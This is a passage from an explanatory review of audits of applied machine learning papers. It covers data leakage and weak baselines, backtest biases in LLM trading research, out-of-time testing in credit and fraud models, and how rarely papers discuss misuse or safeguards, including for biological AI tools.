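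They found unrepresentative data in 90% of the papers and training on information that would not be available when the system was in use in 73%. Over half of the papers tested a system only in the laboratory without discussing its practical limits, and over half did not properly consider attacks on the model itself. These figures include papers in which a pitfall was only partly present. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and authors discussed only 22% of the instances.

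Arp and colleagues also asked researchers to comment on the findings about their papers, which few audits do. Of the 135 researchers contacted, 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. On average, they agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work, so some of the counts are open to dispute. Of those who replied, 92% agreed that laboratory-only tests are common in the field.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how unrepresentative data can inflate a result. Researchers who collect Android apps tend to get harmless ones from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known detector on such a mixture, and it found 96% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it found 85%. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app in the first test was a link to Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps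 came from. Because ten in every eleven apps were harmless, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, and readers of a paper that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

No one seems to have repeated this review exactly, but some of the same researchers worked on a successor about language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined all 72 relevant papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, which either apply language models to security tasks or study the security of the models themselves. Its list of nine pitfalls only partly overlaps with the first review's ten, so the results can't show whether the field has improved since then.

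Leakage was at least likely in 47 of the 72 papers (65%). For 27 of these, the evidence was circumstantial, such as test data that had been public before the model's training ended. The other 20 (28% of the 72) definitely had leakage in at least part of the work. Authors discussed about 16% of all the pitfalls found.

The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model, which affected 53 papers fully and another nine partly. None of them discussed it. Evertz and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a published method for detecting hateful posts on different versions of GPT-4. One version detected 82% of the hateful posts and another detected 41%.

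### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A model can also look useful because researchers compared it with a poor alternative. Engineers use partial differential equations to simulate how air flows over a wing or how heat spreads through a liquid. Standard programs solve these equations step by step on a grid, which can be slow, so many researchers train models to approximate the answers faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether the claimed gains came from fair comparisons.

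They set two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program can also run faster if it uses a coarser grid. In a two-dimensional simulation, halving the resolution leaves a quarter as many grid points and often allows time steps twice as long, which cuts the work by a factor of about eight. Going from a 64 × 64 grid to an 8 × 8 grid takes three halvings:

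8 × 8 × 8 = 512

If a learned model is 500 times faster than the program on the fine grid but only as accurate as the program on the coarse one, the speedup does not show that the model is better. The second rule is to compare against an efficient standard method for the equation, since some methods are many times slower than others.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed or cost of a learned solver with that of a standard method on fluid-related equations. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver was better. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, 14 were fair and two were in doubt. When unsure, they usually gave an article the benefit of the doubt. The articles with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains.

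McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to re-run comparisons from ten articles. In seven, the standard method now beat the learned one. One claimed thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown, and another shrank to sevenfold. The ten articles don't represent the whole literature, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited ones on simple one- and two-dimensional problems.

Their evidence that researchers leave out bad results is more mixed. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 (95%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. Authors tend to put good news in abstracts, so this doesn't show how many failures went unpublished.

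McGreivy and Hakim then compared the 76 articles with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, a method widely known to be slower than standard solvers for these problems. Relative speed or computing requirements appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the first group and 8% of the second. They treat this as a natural experiment, but the comparison is unfair because articles had to report speed or computing requirements to join the first group but not the second. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if nobody had hidden a bad result.

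McGreivy and Hakim found more direct evidence of selective reporting when they read the articles closely. Some articles gave running times for some equations but not others, and three reported a comparison with a weak baseline in the abstract and with a stronger one later in the text. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence does not prove selective reporting. An engineering firm should at least ask for a comparison at equal accuracy before it replaces its simulation software.

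### New designs and new machines

Structural engineers often want predictions for designs that nobody has tested. *Beyond development* (Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues, 2024) used 3,512 computer simulations of the strength of slotted steel channels. The two most important inputs were steel thickness and slot length, and the dataset contained only nine combinations of the two. The paper compared a random split, which puts examples of every combination in both the training and test sets, with a test that held out whole combinations.

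| Model | Typical error, random split | Typical error, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tuned | 5,591 | 37,320 |
| Random forest, standard | 11,927 | 27,240 |
| Linear model, all inputs | 20,830 | 26,674 |
| Linear model, two inputs | 20,356 | 24,106 |

The errors are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes. The tuned random forest was the best model on the random split and the worst on new combinations, where its error was almost seven times as large. It predicted poorly even for some combinations in the middle of the range, where an engineer might expect a model to interpolate reliably.

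In a second example, which used 164 experiments on concrete walls, two random forests with only one input in common explained almost the same share of the variation in the test data (51% and 52%). These scores give no basis for choosing between the models, although their predictions could easily differ for a new kind of wall. Esteghamati and colleagues did not count how many papers make these mistakes, so their examples show how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

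The right test depends on where the model will be used. Vieira and colleagues recommend holding out whole bearings if a factory will replace its bearings, and whole machines if the model will run on new machines. If a company doesn't record which bearing is which, it can hold out sensors instead, preferably in groups, since one sensor can pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing.

Of the reviews of bearings, software defects, fluid equations and security, only the bearing review recorded what changed between training and test in each paper. None reports how often papers tested on new machines or at new sites. The reviews don't cover structural engineering, batteries, materials or remote sensing, and the work on power systems is a single experiment. The bearing figures can't be generalized to those fields, where the data and testing habits may be quite different.

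### Safety factors and failure modes

Engineers planned for failure long before machine learning. They use safety factors to make a structure stronger than the calculations require. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list how each part could fail, what the consequences would be, and how they would detect the failure. None of the reviews described here counted how often papers use either method, so they can't show whether the tradition has carried over to machine learning.

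A safety factor would not make up for a poor test. Doubling the tuned random forest's error on the random split gives a margin of about 11,200, but the typical error on unseen combinations was more than three times that.

The bearing study comes closest to the older tradition. Vieira and colleagues argue that a missed fault usually costs much more than a false alarm, and they recommend a separate alarm threshold for each type of fault so that engineers can be stricter about the dangerous ones. They also point out that a model that has learned to detect three types of fault may report no fault when a fourth occurs. A test score would not reveal this failure, and the operator should not take a report of no fault to mean that the bearing is healthy.

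## Finance papers: look-ahead, trading costs and tests on later data

In finance, conditions change mainly because time passes. A fund or bank builds a model on past data, and the market may have changed by the time the model is used. Researchers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which simulates its trades on past market data. To reflect real trading fairly, a backtest must use only the information available at each simulated date, cover more than one kind of market, include firms that later failed, and deduct the cost of every trade.

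### How a backtest can mislead

A backtest has look-ahead bias if a simulated decision uses information from its own future. This bias is hard to avoid with language models. If a model's training text runs to the end of 2024, it covers the events of 2023, so in a backtest on 2023 the model may pick the winning shares from memory. Looking up news during the simulation can cause the same problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned content shaped by the events at the US Capitol in 2021. Publishers also edit pages without changing the original date, so a date filter lets some later information through.

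Survivorship bias comes from leaving out firms that went bankrupt or left the stock exchange. Suppose that 90 of 100 firms survive the year and return 10% on average, while the other ten lose 80%:

survivors only: 10%

all firms: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × (−80%) = 1%

Choosing shares at random would seem to earn 10% in a backtest on the survivors, but a real investor would have earned 1%.

This bias can enter through a seemingly harmless rule for choosing shares. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FinCon, a trading system whose developers built portfolios only from shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. A firm that collapsed early in the test period, and so dropped out of the news, could fail that requirement. Nobody has estimated how much the rule affected FinCon's returns.

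Trading costs include commissions and the spread, which is the gap between the price at which a trader can buy and the lower price at which the trader can sell. A large order can also push the price in the wrong direction. Traders measure these costs in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose that buying and later selling (a round trip) costs 10 basis points, and that a strategy replaces its whole portfolio on each of about 250 trading days:

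250 × 0.10% = 25 percentage points a year

Ignoring compounding, a strategy that makes 250 round trips a year at 10 basis points each loses 25 percentage points a year to trading costs. If it earned 20% before costs, it would lose money, and it would break even only if each round trip cost 8 basis points. With one round trip a month, costs would total only 1.2 points a year, so leaving them out overstates returns most for strategies that trade often.

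### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Trading papers often summarise performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. It measures return per unit of risk, usually over a year. The long-run figure for the US stock market is roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

A strategy with no merit has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but in a backtest of T years its measured ratio will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. If researchers try N independent strategies of this kind and report only the best, its expected Sharpe ratio is about

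(1/√T) × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies and one year of data, this gives

0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.5

| Worthless strategies tried | Six-month test | One-year test | Three-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
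| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

A worthless strategy has less than a 1% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over a year, so that result would be strong evidence of merit if researchers had chosen a single strategy in advance. But if they tried 100 worthless strategies, the best would have a ratio of about 2.5 by chance. The published result could look the same either way, so readers need to know how many strategies the researchers tried.

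Language models make it easy to try many strategies, since every new prompt or memory setting creates another one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, researchers combine four prompts with three memory settings and run each combination five times. They are choosing among 12 options if they pick the combination with the best average, and among up to 60 if they pick the best single run.

These options are not independent, because similar prompts tend to produce similar trades. Putting 60 into the formula would therefore correct too much. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, instead uses an effective number of independent trials. It also requires details that trading papers rarely give, such as how much the Sharpe ratios varied between trials.

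Repeating trials doesn't correct for choosing settings based on test results. FinMem, which describes another trading system, reports five repeated trials and a significance test, but according to Xu and colleagues, it selected the risk setting that earned the most in the test period.

### Zhang's audit of trading papers

Zhang's audit from November 2026 gives the most detailed counts for trading papers. It covers 91 papers, mostly preprints from 2024 to 2026, from a curated collection of 233 on trading with language models and related topics. Sixteen of the 91 had no trading test. Before any papers were coded, Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions, five hypotheses and the analysis script.

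| Practice | Papers (of 75 with a trading test) |
|---|---|
| No trading costs deducted | 38 (51%) |
| Costs at a flat rate | 30 (40%) |
| Costs estimated from market data | 7 (9%) |
| Look-ahead through the model's training not discussed | 30 (40%) |
| Acknowledged but not controlled | 24 (32%) |
| Controlled | 21 (28%) |
| No number of trials given | 45 (60%) |
| Number of trials given | 23 (31%) |
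| Result adjusted for the number of trials | 7 (9%) |
| Comparison with simply holding the assets or an index | 47 (63%) |
| Public code | 22 (29%) |
| Costs, a look-ahead control and a number of trials | 5 (7%) |

The tests were also short. Of the 69 papers that stated the length of their test, half tested over 12 months or less, and 18 over six months or less. Of the 54 papers that stated how many assets they traded, 20 traded ten or fewer.

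The model's training data overlapped the test period in 22 papers, and another 29 didn't give enough information to tell. Zhang found that 50 of these 51 papers (98%) had no control for the possible overlap. This is less serious than it sounds, because the way the 51 were selected nearly guarantees it. The most common controls are to test on data from after the model's training ended or to trade live, and papers that clearly did either would usually not be among the 51. The remaining control is to use a model trained solely on text from before each test date, which only one of the 75 papers did.

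The share of all 75 papers with an uncontrolled overlap is more informative. It is between 28%, if only the papers with a known overlap had one, and 67%, if all the unclear papers did too. Zhang used only what each paper stated, but could have narrowed this range by looking up the training dates that developers publish for their models.

Three of the five hypotheses failed. The two that passed were that tests would be short and that most papers with a possible overlap would not address it.

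- Zhang predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would say how many strategies they had tried and fewer than 5% would adjust for it. In fact 40% gave a number or an adjusted result, and 9% adjusted. However, 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a number were counting repeated runs of one strategy. Without those, the share falls to 23%.
- Zhang expected shorter tests to go with higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the correlation among them was −0.10. With so few papers, it would have had to reach about −0.48 to pass.
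- Zhang expected papers that deducted costs to report lower Sharpe ratios. Their median was 1.62, against 3.46 for papers that did not, but there were only two papers in the second group. To pass, those two would have had to rank first and second, or first and third, among the 13.

The last two failures are therefore weak evidence on whether short tests and missing costs inflate results. The median Sharpe ratio among the 13 papers was 2.0, which is what the formula gives for the best of about 25 worthless strategies tested for a year.

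Language models did all the coding. If they overlooked a cost assumption in an appendix, Zhang's quote check would not catch it, and the 51% would be too high. The second coder agreed about costs on all 18 papers checked, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 15%.

Zhang also builds and sells research tools in this field, and a finding that existing papers are weak could help sell those tools. Zhang disclosed this, published the codes and quotes, and reported the failed hypotheses, so deliberate distortion seems unlikely. Zhang also logged a mistake in the first version of the script that forced the 98% figure to be 100% regardless of the data. Even so, another team should repeat the count on papers that Zhang did not collect.

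### Why other audits give different counts

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers that applied language models to finance, published from 2023 to 2025 at leading machine learning, language processing and financial AI conferences. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 systems that chose trades and whose results were tested in some way. The two studies' results look very different from each other and from Zhang's.

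| | Zhang | Kong and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 75 with a trading test | 164 on any financial task | 80 trading systems |
| Look-ahead | 21 (28%) control for what the model has read | 44 (27%) mention it | 50 (62.5%) describe a split by time |
| Costs | 37 (49%) deduct trading costs | At most 28% mention costs | 47 (59%) state trading costs |
| Failed firms | Not counted | 2 (1%) mention survivorship bias | 48 (60%) describe the choice of assets or the handling of survivorship |

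The 28% and 27% for look-ahead agree only by coincidence, because mentioning a bias is much easier than controlling for it. The figure most comparable to Kong and colleagues' 27% is the 60% of Zhang's papers (45 of 75) that either acknowledged look-ahead through the model's training or controlled for it. Much of the gap between 27% and 60% probably comes from the choice of papers. Kong and colleagues included work on tasks such as answering questions about company documents, where there is less reason to discuss backtests.

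Splitting data by time does not necessarily control for look-ahead. Suppose researchers tune a strategy on prices from 2019 to 2021 and test it on 2022. This is a proper split by time, but if the strategy relies on a language model trained on text up to 2024, that text may include information about what happened in 2022. Xia and colleagues would count a paper reporting this test among their 50, but Zhang would not count it as controlling for look-ahead.

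The figures for failed firms differ most, at 1% and 60%. Xia and colleagues put asset selection and the handling of survivorship in one category, and they recorded whether a paper documented this, not how well it was done. A paper that explained why it traded 30 large companies could apparently count without including any failed firms.

Xia and colleagues' totals also combine two groups of systems that they collected and checked differently. They found 19 in an initial search and checked part of the coding for these with a second reading. They found the other 61 in a later search of a single preprint server and coded them only once.

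| Practice | First group (19) | Second group (61) |
|---|---|---|
| Split by time | 2 (11%) | 48 (79%) |
| Trading costs | 1 (5%) | 46 (75%) |
| Choice of assets or survivorship | 1 (5%) | 47 (77%) |
| When and how trades take place | 11 (58%) | 36 (59%) |

Papers are unlikely to have improved this much between the two searches. If half of all trading papers stated their costs, as Zhang's count suggests, a random sample of 19 would include at most one that did about once in 26,000 draws. The coders probably judged the first group more strictly than the second, though the searches also found different kinds of papers. The combined figure of 59% for costs is not close to either group's rate, so it is a poor estimate for the field.

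Xu and colleagues applied the strictest standard to 18 papers chosen by hand, though each question applied to only 14 to 16 of them. No paper fully documented when its information became available, what its model might have read, its trading costs, or how its assets and reported strategy were chosen. None of the 14 papers with relevant backtests reconstructed which firms were available at each date or dealt with firms that later disappeared. Half of the 14 gave no information on trading costs, close to Zhang's 51%, though the two collections may share papers.

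Their result for market regimes is less clear. To count, a paper had to report separate results for at least two defined periods, such as a rising and a falling market. The text lists four papers that did so, but the table marks six. Either way, most of the 14 papers had no such comparison. Of the 10 papers with complete dates, 8 had no continuous test lasting a full year, and a short test can easily fall within a single market regime.

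Ignorance of the problem does not seem to explain the missing tests. Of the 50 people who completed a survey by Kong and colleagues, 35 considered look-ahead bias very or extremely critical, but only 11 often or always ran technical checks for such biases. Fewer than half of the 112 participants finished the survey, so those who did may be more concerned than most.

### Proposed reporting minimums

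Zhang proposes six lines that every trading paper should include:

1. the dates of the test and the number of assets
2. the model, the date its training data end, and whether the test comes later
3. the trading costs, and the cost at which the profit disappears
4. the number of strategies, prompts or settings tried
5. a result adjusted for that number
6. a comparison with a benchmark or with suitably matched random choices

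The list is good because it is short and covers details that readers can't work out for themselves. The third line is especially useful to a fund, which can compare the break-even cost with its own trading costs. But the list doesn't cover failed firms, so a paper could complete all six lines even if its backtest included only firms that survived.

Kong and colleagues propose a stricter checklist, in which a result that fails any part can't support a claim about real use. It requires the list of assets for each date to include firms that later failed, and the information used to have been available at the time. It also covers costs and delays, evidence for the model's explanations, and whether the model can decline to trade. None of its five parts covers the number of strategies tried, so a paper could pass even if it reported only the best of 100. Xu and colleagues cover both failed firms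 and the record of strategies tried, and also ask for results in different market regimes.

One objection to such requirements is that historical records of failed firms and of data as they stood on each date are often expensive, which puts small research groups at a disadvantage. Kong and colleagues reply that a group without the data should make a narrower claim. This seems right, and it adds no expense. A paper can describe its result as a test on 30 large surviving companies in 2024, and a fund will then know what remains to be tested. Reporting the number of strategies tried also adds no expense if researchers keep a log from the start.

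### Credit scoring papers

A credit scoring model predicts whether a borrower will repay. Lenders have to wait to find out, so even a new model relies on old data. A common definition of default is being 90 days late within 12 months of receiving a loan (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025, *PDx*). A lender that builds a model in January 2026 with this definition can use only loans made by January 2025, and interest rates or the mix of applicants may have changed since. An out-of-time test, which uses loans made after the training loans, shows how well a model predicts after such changes.

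*Credit Scoring Methods*, a review of 110 journal articles published between 2016 and June 2021, found that 86.5% used either a held-out test set or cross-validation, compared with 96.6% in an earlier review's sample from 2012 to 2015. More of the later articles combined several methods and were counted in a separate category, so the fall does not mean that testing got worse.

The 86.5% figure means that most authors tested on borrowers the model had not seen, but not necessarily on later borrowers. The review names only five articles with an out-of-time test, about 5% of 110, but these seem to be examples rather than a full count. The review is a draft and gives the number of articles as 110 in one place and 73 in another, and no whole number of articles out of either total comes to 86.5%.

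The choice of data may explain why out-of-time tests are uncommon. The review lists about 40 papers that used the same German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, which can't support an out-of-time test because it doesn't record when each person applied. *Machine learning-driven credit risk* (Shi, Tse and colleagues, 2022) also ranked methods across 76 papers by their results on this dataset and a similar Australian one. A method could come first in this ranking without any evidence that it works on later borrowers.

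Amed and colleagues list 47 earlier credit scoring studies with the type of test each used. Nine of the 47 (19%) had an out-of-time test. Four of those nine belong to a small group specifically about using and monitoring models. Without those four, five of 43 studies (12%) had an out-of-time test. These figures suggest that out-of-time tests are uncommon, but they can't give a reliable rate for the field because Amed and colleagues chose the studies to introduce their own system for updating models.

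A good out-of-time test is easy to run if the data have dates. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) tested whether the wording of US companies' annual reports helps to predict bankruptcy. It fitted models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, repeating this for several test years. A model with five financial measures had an average AUROC of 0.84, and a model with a score based on the text reached 0.89. The tenth of companies that the first model ranked riskiest contained 55% of the bankruptcies, compared with 70% for the second model. A lender can use this comparison directly, because it shows what share of bankruptcies staff would catch by reviewing one company in ten.

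### Card fraud papers

Conditions change faster for models that detect card fraud, because criminals switch methods when banks start to block the old ones. Fraud is also so rare that a model could approve every transaction and still be more than 99.8% accurate.

Baisholan, Dietz and colleagues (2025) selected 44 studies from 1,425 records for *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They included only studies that left the share of fraud in the data unchanged and reported at least four performance measures. One European dataset, in which about 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, appeared in 32 of the 44 studies (73%).

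That dataset covers two days in September 2013. Even training on the first day and testing on the second would show only how the model performs a day later. A bank needs to know whether it still works after criminals have spent months trying to get past it. Another review with almost the same title, *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), covered 52 studies and also concentrated on a single benchmark dataset. It cites accuracy of up to 99.98%.

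Baisholan and colleagues examined datasets, algorithms, performance measures and explanations of the models' decisions. They did not set out to count how many studies trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) concludes, without giving a count, that most fraud studies neglect the order of transactions.

It also criticises the many studies that rebalance their data before splitting it into training and test sets. A popular rebalancing method, SMOTE, creates artificial frauds by mixing the details of real ones that resemble each other. If researchers do this before splitting the data at random, the training set can contain artificial frauds made partly from real frauds in the test set. Baisholan and colleagues excluded all studies that rebalanced their data, so the 44 studies they reviewed should be free of this error but can't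 show how common it is elsewhere.

### What nobody has counted

None of these reviews counts how often credit or fraud papers analyse their failures. AUROC weights a missed default on a $500 loan the same as one on a $50,000 loan. A failure analysis would report how much the lender lost through the model's mistakes and which borrowers were wrongly turned away because of them. Some credit papers use profit-based measures, which account for the cost of errors, but an average profit can still hide heavy losses on one type of loan. Three of the 47 studies listed by Amed and colleagues were about fairness between groups of borrowers, but the list gives only each study's main topics, so other studies may also have checked fairness.

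A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it usually trains and tests a model only on those it accepted. If it then uses the model to approve a wider range of applicants, the inputs shift in a way that no test on past loans would reveal. Two of the same 47 studies were about this problem.

Stress tests are also uncounted. These estimate how a model or portfolio would do in severe conditions, such as a recession. Suppose that a bank lends $100 million, its model predicts that 2% of the loans will default, and the bank loses 60% of the value of each loan that does:

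expected loss = $100 million × 2% × 60% = $1.2 million

If a recession doubles every borrower's risk, the loss doubles to $2.4 million. The model would still rank the borrowers in the same order, so its AUROC would barely change, and a paper that reported only AUROC would not show the problem. Xu and colleagues' search for results by market regime is the closest thing to a count of stress tests, but it covers only a few trading papers, and a falling market is not necessarily under severe stress.

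Baptista (2025), in *Money Laundering and Fraud detection under concept drift*, observes that earlier reviews focused on how rare fraud is and how few labelled cases there are, rather than on how fraud changes over time. Supervisors' rules on model risk require banks to test their own models. Banks may well run the tests that papers leave out, but they rarely publish the results.

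## How often papers discuss misuse

A model that passes every test under new conditions can still do harm if someone uses it for a purpose its authors never intended. Authors can describe this danger in their paper or say what they have done to prevent it.

### What a misuse statement could say

The risks differ by field, but in each one a sentence or two would be enough to name the main risk and a possible safeguard. These are invented examples:

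| Field | Model | Possible misuse | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Adds realistic tumours to scans, to create training data | Someone supports a false insurance claim with an altered scan | Clinics keep original files that an insurer can check |
| Finance | Predicts how share prices respond to news | Someone plants false news to move a price | The authors limit access and keep records of use |
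| Engineering | Detects attacks on an industrial control system | An attacker uses a copy to learn what goes unnoticed | The authors publish the method but not the working detector |
| Chemistry and biology | Designs molecules for new drugs | Someone looks for harmful molecules instead | Only researchers with verified identities can use the model |

A paper that warns only of biased or mistaken outputs discusses harm but not misuse. Altering a scan to fool a hospital's diagnostic model is an attack on the model rather than a misuse of it. Arp and colleagues' review of security papers checked whether authors considered attacks on their own models, so it doesn't show how often they considered misuse.

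### Highly cited machine learning papers

The best-known count is in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021). They took the 100 most cited papers from the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and rated its treatment of negative consequences.

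| Negative potential | Papers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 98 |
| Mentioned but not discussed | 1 |
| Discussed | 1 |
| Discussed in a way that deepens understanding | 0 |

At most two of the 100 papers raised misuse in the parts that the team read, since "negative potential" covers every kind of harm. Two people rated 40% of the papers, and their agreement was substantial. Such statements were so rare that this agreement is only weak evidence that the raters would notice them. But the team also read these parts of each paper sentence by sentence, so they probably missed few.

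The 98% is a poor guide to applied papers today. All 100 papers appeared before 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to write about the broader impact of their work. Most were about methods, and 68 mentioned no societal need that the work might serve. Misuse is easier to foresee for a paper with a definite use, such as detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, than for one on a faster training algorithm, which may have no particular misuse to describe.

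### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Nature*, examined where research ended up. The sample included more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Scimex's summary for journalists. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. According to Nature Asia, the number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

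These figures measure use and don't show how many authors warned of surveillance. A system that extracts data about people isn't necessarily harmful. A driverless car, for example, has to detect pedestrians.

The study found that papers tended to describe people as "objects", which hides the connection with surveillance. Some of this is probably habit, because "object detection" is the field's ordinary term for finding anything in an image. An auditor of misuse statements who searched for the word "surveillance" would miss many of the most relevant papers.

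### Safeguards on biological models

Biology has the most detailed counts, because some models that help to design proteins or predict how viruses behave could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a database of 1,196 models, of which 3.2% had any documented safeguard. To build it, Epoch AI searched academic databases for models released since September 2024, found about 34,000 candidate papers, and used language models to filter them and extract details from those that remained.

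Even that figure is flattering, because the database includes frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Epoch AI gives only percentages, but they fit the following counts:

| | Frontier language models (22) | All other models (1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Risk assessment before release | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |

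The second column is closer to the applied papers that a hospital or drug company would read. Of the 17 models with safeguards, about 11 had extra safety training, and about six were trained on data from which the developers had removed dangerous sequences. Only one filtered requests or outputs during use, while nearly all the frontier models with safeguards did.

Staff at Epoch AI checked every model recorded as having a safeguard, so few of the 17 should be mistakes. They did not check most of the models recorded as having none. If the software missed half of the real cases, the share would still be only about 3%.

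The count of 17 also excludes papers that warn of misuse but include no safeguard, such as a paper that only warns that its model could help to design a toxin. The share of papers that discuss misuse could therefore be well above 1.4%.

Not all 1,174 models need a safeguard. If 5% of them (59) were dangerous enough to need one, and all 17 safeguards were on those models, then 29% of the dangerous models had one. If 23% (270) were dangerous, the share would be only 6%. The database can't show which of these very different shares is closer to the truth.

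*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reports an earlier Epoch AI count, which found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. That count gave priority to recent models that were especially capable, large or influential, and the most capable tended to have more safeguards, so the difference from 1.4% is not evidence of a decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a figure of 3% of 375 biological tools, which is probably based on the same dataset rather than independent evidence.

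The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools for their potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they put 13 tools (23%) in the red category, for high concern, and 15 in amber, for tools that need a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 were in neither category.

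RAND's summary gives no count of safeguards, but other reports include figures on access. A review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describes what appears to be the same analysis. It reports that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, which is consistent with eight of the 13. The analysis also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. With 57 tools, it could have missed a weak correlation. Still, if developers routinely considered misuse before release, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to get.

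The most useful figure would be the share of the 13 red tools whose papers discuss misuse. Neither project reports it.

### How authors answer the NeurIPS safeguards question

NeurIPS authors attach a checklist to their papers, answering each item "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable) with a short justification. Two items concern misuse. Under item 10, authors say whether they discuss the positive and negative effects of their work on society, and the guidelines list malicious use among the negative ones. Under item 11, they say whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Suitable safeguards include rules for users, restricted access and safety filters.

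According to the guidelines, N/A under item 11 means the paper "poses no such risks". But they don't define high risk, so authors decide for themselves. Authors who release a risky model without safeguards should answer "no", but N/A is more comfortable because "no" draws attention to the problem. Under item 10, authors who answer "no" or N/A are supposed to explain why their work has no effect on society, but the guidelines for item 11 have no similar instruction.

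In *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence–structure co-design*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses existing models to design proteins, DNA and RNA. Under item 10, they acknowledge that such methods may have "dual-use implications", meaning that people could use them for harm as well as good. They still answer N/A under item 11, explaining that they release no new pretrained model or scraped dataset and evaluated their designs only on a computer. They add that any code they release will include a warning that its outputs need expert review and biosafety screening before any experiment. Elsewhere in the checklist, they promise to release the code once the paper is accepted.

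Answering N/A is reasonable if item 11 covers only data and models, as its wording suggests, but under the guidelines N/A means that there is no risk of misuse. A method that gets better designs out of existing models could add to that risk even though its authors release no model.

*Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (Maus, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose drug-like molecules and short proteins that kill bacteria. The paper links to code and includes laboratory tests of some of the proteins. Its authors answered "yes" on broader impacts and N/A on safeguards. Their only justification for the N/A is that they release no new data or models "with potential societal concerns". This doesn't show whether they assessed the risk and found it low or never assessed it.

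Two papers are too few to show how often authors answer this way, but an audit could get opposite results from them, because both would count as considering harm under item 10 and neither would under item 11. Auditors should read the justifications and count how many N/A answers give a reason for thinking the risk is low.

### Medical, engineering and finance journals

None of these counts covers the journals in which most applied papers appear. Birhane and colleagues sampled papers from two machine learning conferences, the *Nature* study covered computer vision, and the biological databases cover models in one part of science. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) looked for similar values to those Birhane and colleagues studied across more of computer science, but left other fields to future work.

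The rate of misuse statements in medical, engineering and finance journals is therefore unknown. It is probably low, because the main medical checklists have no item on misuse and authors rarely include what nobody asks for. But this is a guess, and a hospital or regulator shouldn't quote 98% or 1.4% as if either figure described medical papers.

Auditors could estimate how often papers in one field discuss misuse by reading 300 random papers. If they found no misuse statement, the true share would be at most about 1% (the upper 95% limit, 3/300). They would have to read the full papers, because authors are even less likely to mention misuse in an abstract than to mention an external test.

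The auditors should also judge whether each model has a plausible misuse before they look for a statement about misuse. Editors who want to know whether their authors are careless need the share of papers discussing misuse among those whose models could plausibly be misused, not among all papers.

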